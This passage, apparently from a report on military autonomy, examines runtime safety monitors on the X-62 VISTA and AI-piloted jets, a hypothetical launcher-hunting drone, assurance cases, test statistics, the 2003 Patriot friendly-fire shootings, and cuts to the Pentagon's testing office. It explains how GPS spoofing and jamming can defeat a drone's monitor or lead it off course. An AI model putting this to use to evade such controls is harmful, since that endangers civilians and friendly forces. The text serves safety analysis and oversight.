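| A geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew alongside the fence |
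| All three kinds together | Tried repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is a little generous given that the jet exceeded its g cap in places. It did so because the software used a simple model of how the jet responds to commands. A slightly lower cap would probably have prevented this. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly, since Guardrails did not control airspeed. The researchers suggest adding limits on the jet's pitch and on its wings' angle to the airflow.

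Even if all 14 tests count as successes and were a random sample of flights, the failure rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. But a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits makes each test much more informative than an ordinary flight.

Engineers disagree about whether blending is the best approach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) favours Simplex switching for vehicles with limited computing power, partly because blended controllers are hard to certify. It also attributes jerky control to safety filters, while Hobbs and colleagues associate it mainly with switching. The bouncing near VISTA's altitude floor suggests that blending can cause a similar problem.

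### AI pilots on the same aircraft

DARPA (2026) says earlier flights of VISTA showed that an AI agent could pilot the jet in a dogfight. In May 2024, the aircraft carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour under AI control, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

More recently, AI agents flying the X-62 VISTA used data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*) against a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that VISTA could follow AI commands within limits set by its users. In July, DARPA announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16, with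 a human supervising.

The mathematics behind Guardrails would also apply to these AI pilots, because it does not depend on who gives the commands. The practical results might differ, because an AI pilot trained to win dogfights may spend much more time at the g limit than a human would, and small overshoots would add up.

Test conditions also differ greatly from those of war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight with a neural network flying as a wingman. It assumes no enemy, scenarios planned in advance, and a human safety pilot ready to take over at any time. These precautions are sensible for a test, but the launcher drone would operate without any of them.

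Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a neural network steered a small satellite's sensor towards its target in space while keeping it away from the Sun. They leave the performance of its guardrails to a later paper, so the flight doesn't show how well a monitor would have restrained the network if it had failed.

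### What the guarantee assumes

A runtime monitor's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle, correct measurements, enough control authority (the physical ability to turn or slow in time) and a fallback that is safe.

The model can be wrong in ordinary ways. The one in Guardrails, for example, leaves out the wind. If a 15 m/s wind blows the launcher drone towards a fence as it turns away, the wind carries it an extra 120 metres during the 90° turn, which takes about 8 seconds. The drone then needs 375 metres instead of 255.

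Battle damage can reduce control authority. If a damaged wing limits the drone to a 30° bank, its turning radius grows to about 440 metres. A monitor that still assumes an undamaged drone will start the turn too late. Engineers can require the rule to hold for every wind and every fault within stated bounds, but the drone then has to stay further from the fence even on calm days with no damage.

For a rule such as "attack only launchers", the monitor can measure only the classifier's score, which may be high even when the object is a crane.

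### False satellite positions

An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can make a drone leave its permitted area even when every part of the drone works correctly. Suppose the false signals shift the reported position by 1 metre every second, so that the error is 600 metres after ten minutes. The monitor still keeps the reported position inside the permitted area, but the drone may actually be over a village 300 metres outside it.

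An inertial unit can help to detect this. It calculates the drone's movement from its accelerations and needs no outside signal, but its position error builds up over time. If that error grows by up to 0.5 m/s, a false shift of several metres per second will soon be noticeable. The software may not detect an enemy who shifts the position by 0.4 m/s, because it expects that much disagreement between the two instruments.

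The drone could ignore the satellites and rely on the inertial unit. At a drift of 0.5 metres per second, its position might be wrong by 1,200 metres after 40 minutes. To be sure of staying inside the box, it would have to keep 1,200 metres from every side, which leaves 58 of the 100 square kilometres. A 200-metre margin would be enough for less than seven minutes. Matching camera images to a stored map can correct the drift, except over featureless ground or in cloud.

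The drone also needs a plan for when its instruments give conflicting readings. The F-16 system must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. This rule works in an F-16 because a conscious pilot can usually take over. On the launcher drone, switching off the monitor would leave the untrusted controller without any limits. The drone should instead lose permission to fire and head for the middle of the box using the inertial unit.

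### A lost radio link

A civilian drone that loses contact with its operator often flies home. A satellite in trouble may enter safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun and calls ground control. Either response may stop the mission, but that is usually acceptable in peacetime. In combat, every standard response has a serious drawback:

| Response to a lost link | What can go wrong |
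|---|---|
| Fly home | The enemy follows the drone to its launch site, or friendly air defences mistake it for an attacker |
| Circle and wait | The drone uses up its fuel where the enemy can shoot at it |
| Land | The enemy captures the drone and studies its classifier |
| Continue the mission | Nobody can cancel an attack that has become unlawful |

The enemy can also trigger the response on purpose. If the drone always flies home when it loses the link, the enemy can protect the launchers with just a jammer. If the enemy can also fake satellite signals, the drone may instead fly to a place the enemy chooses. In 2011 an Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had captured an American RQ-170 drone this way, by jamming its communications and then making it land in Iran as if it were at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

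Treating flying and firing separately lets the drone lose permission to attack as soon as the link fails, while it continues to search and record what it finds. Simple conventional software could fly this search even if the monitor had flagged the planner as unreliable. Before take-off, the commander should choose a route home that does not lead the enemy straight to the launch crew, and should tell friendly air defences about it.

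Some commanders will want the drone to keep attacking when it has no link to its operator. The area and time limits then have to substitute for the operator's control. Relying on them is easier to justify for five minutes over an empty desert than for 40 minutes over an area with 990 other vehicles.

### A missile already in flight

A drone can always hold fire until it releases a missile. After that, the missile can't stop or circle for long, and it will come down somewhere.

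Suppose it can accelerate sideways at 12 m/s². With t seconds left before impact, it can move the point of impact by about

½ × 12 × t² metres.

The missile can move its impact point by 600 metres if it starts to turn ten seconds before impact, by 54 metres at three seconds and by 6 metres at one second. If the explosion is dangerous within 50 metres, a monitor can spare people at the aim point by steering the missile away only if the turn starts about three seconds or more before impact.

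The new point of impact must also be safe. With ten vehicles per square kilometre, a randomly chosen point has about an 8% chance of being within 50 metres of a vehicle, and there may also be people nearby on foot or in houses. Detonating the missile in the air can scatter fragments over anyone below. Disarming the warhead still leaves a heavy object falling at high speed, and perhaps unexploded material that a child could find later.

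The drone therefore needs to choose a safe place to divert the missile before it fires. The Simplex test can be extended to the release decision, so that the drone may fire only if the missile could still be diverted to a known empty field at any point before the last three seconds of its flight. Near a town there may be no such field, and the drone should then hold fire.

Somebody also has to decide what the missile does if it loses its own link. If it always turns away, the enemy can protect each launcher with a jammer, but if it always continues, nobody can call it off when a school bus appears. Continuing may be reasonable in an empty desert, but near a road the missile should turn away, even though this will waste some missiles on false alarms. In a 20-second flight, it has about 17 seconds to turn away.

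## Testing the requirements together

The launcher drone can turn a missile away from a school bus only if its camera, classifier, navigation unit and written rules all work at the same time. Engineers can test each part separately and still not know how often all the parts work together. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

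### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes how to build an assurance case for military AI. The case starts from one top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence would support each one and who must accept it. They then test and fix the system until those people accept the whole case.

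For the launcher drone, the top-level claim might be that this version attacks a wrong vehicle on fewer than 1 in 100 missions, in open country and dry weather. Part of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never fires while its reported position is outside the box | Proof of the release logic | The hardware works and someone entered the right box |
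| The reported position is within 200 m of the true one | Test flights, some under jamming | The enemy's jammers resemble the testers' |
| At most 1 in 10,000 other vehicles scores above the firing threshold | Labelled pictures | The mission resembles the pictures |
| Operators abort most wrong attacks | Trials with trained operators | The radio link works |

The case needs an argument that the smaller claims add up to the top-level one, and here they don't, even if every row is true. With 990 other vehicles in the box, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle means a wrong attack on about one mission in ten. Operators would have to stop nine out of ten of these attacks for the top-level claim to hold, and they can't stop any when the link is jammed.

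Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk and the choice of tests to developers and their organisations, and say that practical use will require more detail. A case could therefore be fully documented and still accept too much risk. The framework is mainly valuable because it brings separate reviews together. In one of its examples, security testers check a robot for ordinary software flaws but never try manipulated images, while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, although a manipulated image could make it move dangerously.

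### Failures between the machine and its operator

The claim about operators is particularly hard to support because people react to a machine's faults in different ways. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a way to find such problems early in design in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. Analysts diagram what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where one passes information to the other. At each point they ask, for example, whether the output jumps after a small change in the input, whether it comes with a measure of confidence, and whether its quality declines gradually in unusual conditions. They also ask whether the person will use the output as its designers intended.

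The method applies to high-stakes systems, and its worked example is an AI assistant for air traffic controllers at an invented airport. The assistant recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue, but the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. Larwood and colleagues reason that this failure may lead the controller either to start ignoring the assistant or to follow it without understanding. They also trace the failure back to possible causes, such as unusual data or a queue that changes with every small update.

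Some designs reduce a fault as it passes through the system. If the launcher drone's score flickers around the firing threshold, the display could change its label only after the score has moved clearly past it. The operator would then see a steady label, but it would hide some of the classifier's uncertainty. Larwood and colleagues did not try their method on a real system, and it lists possible failures but not how often they occur, which has to be measured in trials.

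### The number of trials

The chance of n independent trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−pn) when the failure rate p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean trials, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n, approximately.

To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. For the launcher drone, 30,000 missions of 40 minutes would take 20,000 flying hours, or more than two years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

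A weapon that only just meets the claim, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000, which is nearly 30 times better than the claim.

Testers might count vehicles instead of missions, since 30 flights past 1,000 vehicles each give 30,000 trials. But vehicles seen on the same flight share the weather, the light and the camera, so the trials aren't independent. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

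1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of vehicles per flight and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the 30,000 vehicles are worth about 2,700 independent trials, which support a claim of roughly 1 in 900.

### Simulated missions

A simulator might fly 30,000 missions overnight, but the bound then applies to simulated missions. Let s be the share of real missions that contain something the simulator leaves out. The failure rate in the field is

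(1 − s) × (rate in simulated conditions) + s × (rate in missing conditions).

Suppose the simulator can't reproduce wet camouflage netting, which appears on 1% of real missions and causes a failure on half of those. The drone then fails on at least 0.5% of real missions, fifty times the claimed rate, even if it never fails in the simulator. Showing that such gaps affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions would take 30,000 real missions without encountering one.

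Such gaps are common. For example, the networks in the Navy and Air Force laboratory tests made more mistakes on real radar images than on clean simulated ones.

Simulation is much better at finding faults, because engineers can check each simulated failure with a few real flights. In December 2025 GAO recommended that DoD's test policies include digital twins, simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. GAO made 13 recommendations in total, and the department fully accepted seven.

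### Retesting after a change

Retraining changes a network's parameters, so 30,000 clean trials of the old classifier don't establish the error rate of the new one. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment after major changes, at regular intervals, and whenever an unexpected risk appears. The regular checks matter because the enemy can change its vehicles while the software stays the same.

An easy first step is to run the new version on the old test pictures. Engineers should compare the results picture by picture, because both versions could label 9,500 of 10,000 pictures correctly even if the new one fixes 200 old mistakes and makes 200 new ones. If the new mistakes all involve cranes, operators who learned the old version's weaknesses will look for the wrong problems. The old pictures also can't show how well the new version handles whatever prompted the retraining, such as a new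 type of launcher.

Full retesting is slow. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that a user test of one version of the Patriot air-defence system's software ran from May 2012 to January 2013, with a second round of regression tests (checks that a change has not broken something that used to work). An army that retrained a classifier every month would produce about eight new versions in that time.

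Engineers can save some work by keeping the parts separate. If only the classifier changes, the proof of the release logic still holds, but they need new evidence about the classifier's errors and how well operators catch them.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same wrong target 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same targets, all three will miss 1 in 10, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

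Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of wrong targets fool all three safeguards, and each also misses about 9% of the rest independently. Each still misses 10% overall, but all three together now miss

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 in 93. Separate tests would not reveal this, because each would still find a miss rate of 10%. Testers have to run all three on the same targets, and need about 3,000 wrong targets with no joint miss to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

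The launcher drone's safeguards overlap a great deal. Suppose the evening sun has warmed the folded boom of a crane, so that it looks like a missile tube in infrared. The network produces raw numbers of 6 for "launcher" and 0 for "other vehicle", which give a score of 0.998. Temperature scaling with T = 1.2 lowers this to 0.993, still above a threshold of 0.99. The heat map highlights the boom, which is faithful because the network did respond to it. The label "launcher" satisfies the rule "attack only launchers". Secure software passes all of this to the release logic unaltered.

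The label, the confidence score, the explanation and the target rule all depend on one image and one network, but an operator might think that four separate checks had approved the target. A radar reading or a list of building sites would be a better check, because the warm boom would not affect it. A limit on the number of missiles would still work, but it would only cap the number of deaths.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

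Such overlaps can kill people, as they did with the US Army's Patriot system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's computers classify the objects that its radar tracks and display the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Fox News reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado, on the night of 22–23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute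 to decide. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine chose its own targets.

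On 2 April, ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the friend-or-foe systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted by Arms Control Wonk) and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some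 of their skill at tracking other aircraft.

### Whether the four requirements would have saved the Tornado

Nobody can rerun that night with a different system, so any answer is reasoning rather than evidence. Patriot also classified targets by rules that people had written, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is.

Explainability would probably not have helped the crew. A faithful explanation might have read "fast, descending towards you, no friend-or-foe reply", which was all true and would have sounded like a good reason to fire. Explainability could have helped more before the war, because the criteria were readable enough for someone to ask how many returning jets would meet them, but only if someone had actually checked them against local conditions.

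**Calibrated uncertainty** had a better chance of preventing the loss of the Tornado. Suppose, using invented numbers, that allied aircraft made 1,000 flights a day, one of which matched the missile criteria and gave no reply, and that Iraq fired one real anti-radiation missile every ten days. Ten out of eleven such symbols would be friendly aircraft, and a calibrated display would show a 9% chance of a missile. Even if the crew considered losing their own battery as bad as losing the Tornado, they should have fired only if that chance was above 50%. Waiting would probably have been enough, since the inquiry thought Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the war had just begun, so nobody had the local data for such an estimate, and an estimate based on test-range data could have shown high confidence in the wrong answer.

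**Secure software** would not have prevented the deaths. There was no intruder and, according to the inquiry, the computer applied its criteria as programmed. A proof would have confirmed that the code met a bad specification. The same kind of analysis might have been more useful on the Tornado, where some power failures triggered no warning. A senior RAF commander later recommended changing the equipment so that every type of failure would trigger a warning.

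Of the three requirements, a **mission-level constraint** seems the most likely to have saved the Tornado, which was following the published speed and height for aircraft returning to the base. A rule against firing at anything on that route, at that speed and height, would have needed only measurements that Patriot already made. But an enemy missile on the same path could then have hit the battery, and the rule would have had to reach a crew with poor communications. The existing rules of engagement were also constraints, and the crew fired while obeying them.

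The case also shows how safeguards can share a weakness. The missing reply helped cause Patriot to classify the Tornado as a missile and also removed the crew's main reason to doubt that classification, so one faulty power supply probably defeated both checks. The missing communications equipment left the crew without a wider view of the airspace, and the inquiry thought it might also explain the missing codes. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the accident as a "swiss-cheese" effect, in which several problems compound. The description fits, but it could suggest that the problems coincided by chance, when several of them had a common cause.

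### The Pentagon's testing office

DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of new weapons, is largely responsible for finding such overlaps before a war. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work.

The figures for the cuts vary. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), which also cites GAO, gives 126 posts before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the loss of nearly 100. By any of these counts, the office lost most of its civilian staff within weeks and had regained only some of them by January.

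The number of weapons programmes under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. The Pentagon expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year, but by May 2026 it had not given Congress an analysis to support them, according to Senator Warren's office.

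Fast-track programmes get the least scrutiny. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 of them in February 2026. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. Cheap drones with frequent software updates seem likely candidates for this route.

Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office also removed its public annual reports from its website. The department called this a security measure, according to the watchdog group POGO, which found the files still online but unlinked in mid-August and posted its own copies. Congress may reverse part of this, since the December defence bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives has a section on the office's deputy directors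 and the availability of its annual reports.

The pressure for speed could also weaken the rules. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons could lead to friendly fire. He also feared that an enemy might provoke such accidents so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases.

### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

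Under a US policy dating from 1974, lawyers review whether a new weapon has any lawful use before American forces use it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that this legal review, the senior review of autonomous weapons and the technical tests are separate processes that draw on the same evidence. Sharing evidence saves work, but it is another shared weakness, because one misleading set of test results could distort all three.

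Retraining makes testing harder still. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. A fault found at the end of testing may also affect every later version built on that one. Wood and Hamilton therefore propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. A lawyer who saw the launcher drone's training pictures in the first month could ask why they included no cranes, while it was still easy to add some.

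The advisers would advise companies only on request and could not stop anything. Companies might welcome them for that reason, but those with the most to hide could choose not to ask. Advisers who help design a weapon may also become reluctant to find fault with it, so someone else should conduct the final review.

### Records of accidents and near misses

The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help with the hardest part of an assurance case, finding conditions that nobody thought to test. Near misses are especially useful because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies. In 2003, for example, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar in response.

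A public database of AI incidents already lists both Patriot shootings, using press accounts such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The title of its Tornado entry attributes the missile to the US Air Force, though the battery belonged to the Army. An engineer could not use such an entry to correct Patriot's criteria. A military database would need detail like that in the British inquiry, including how the system classified the target, what the crew saw, how long they had and which equipment had failed without warning.
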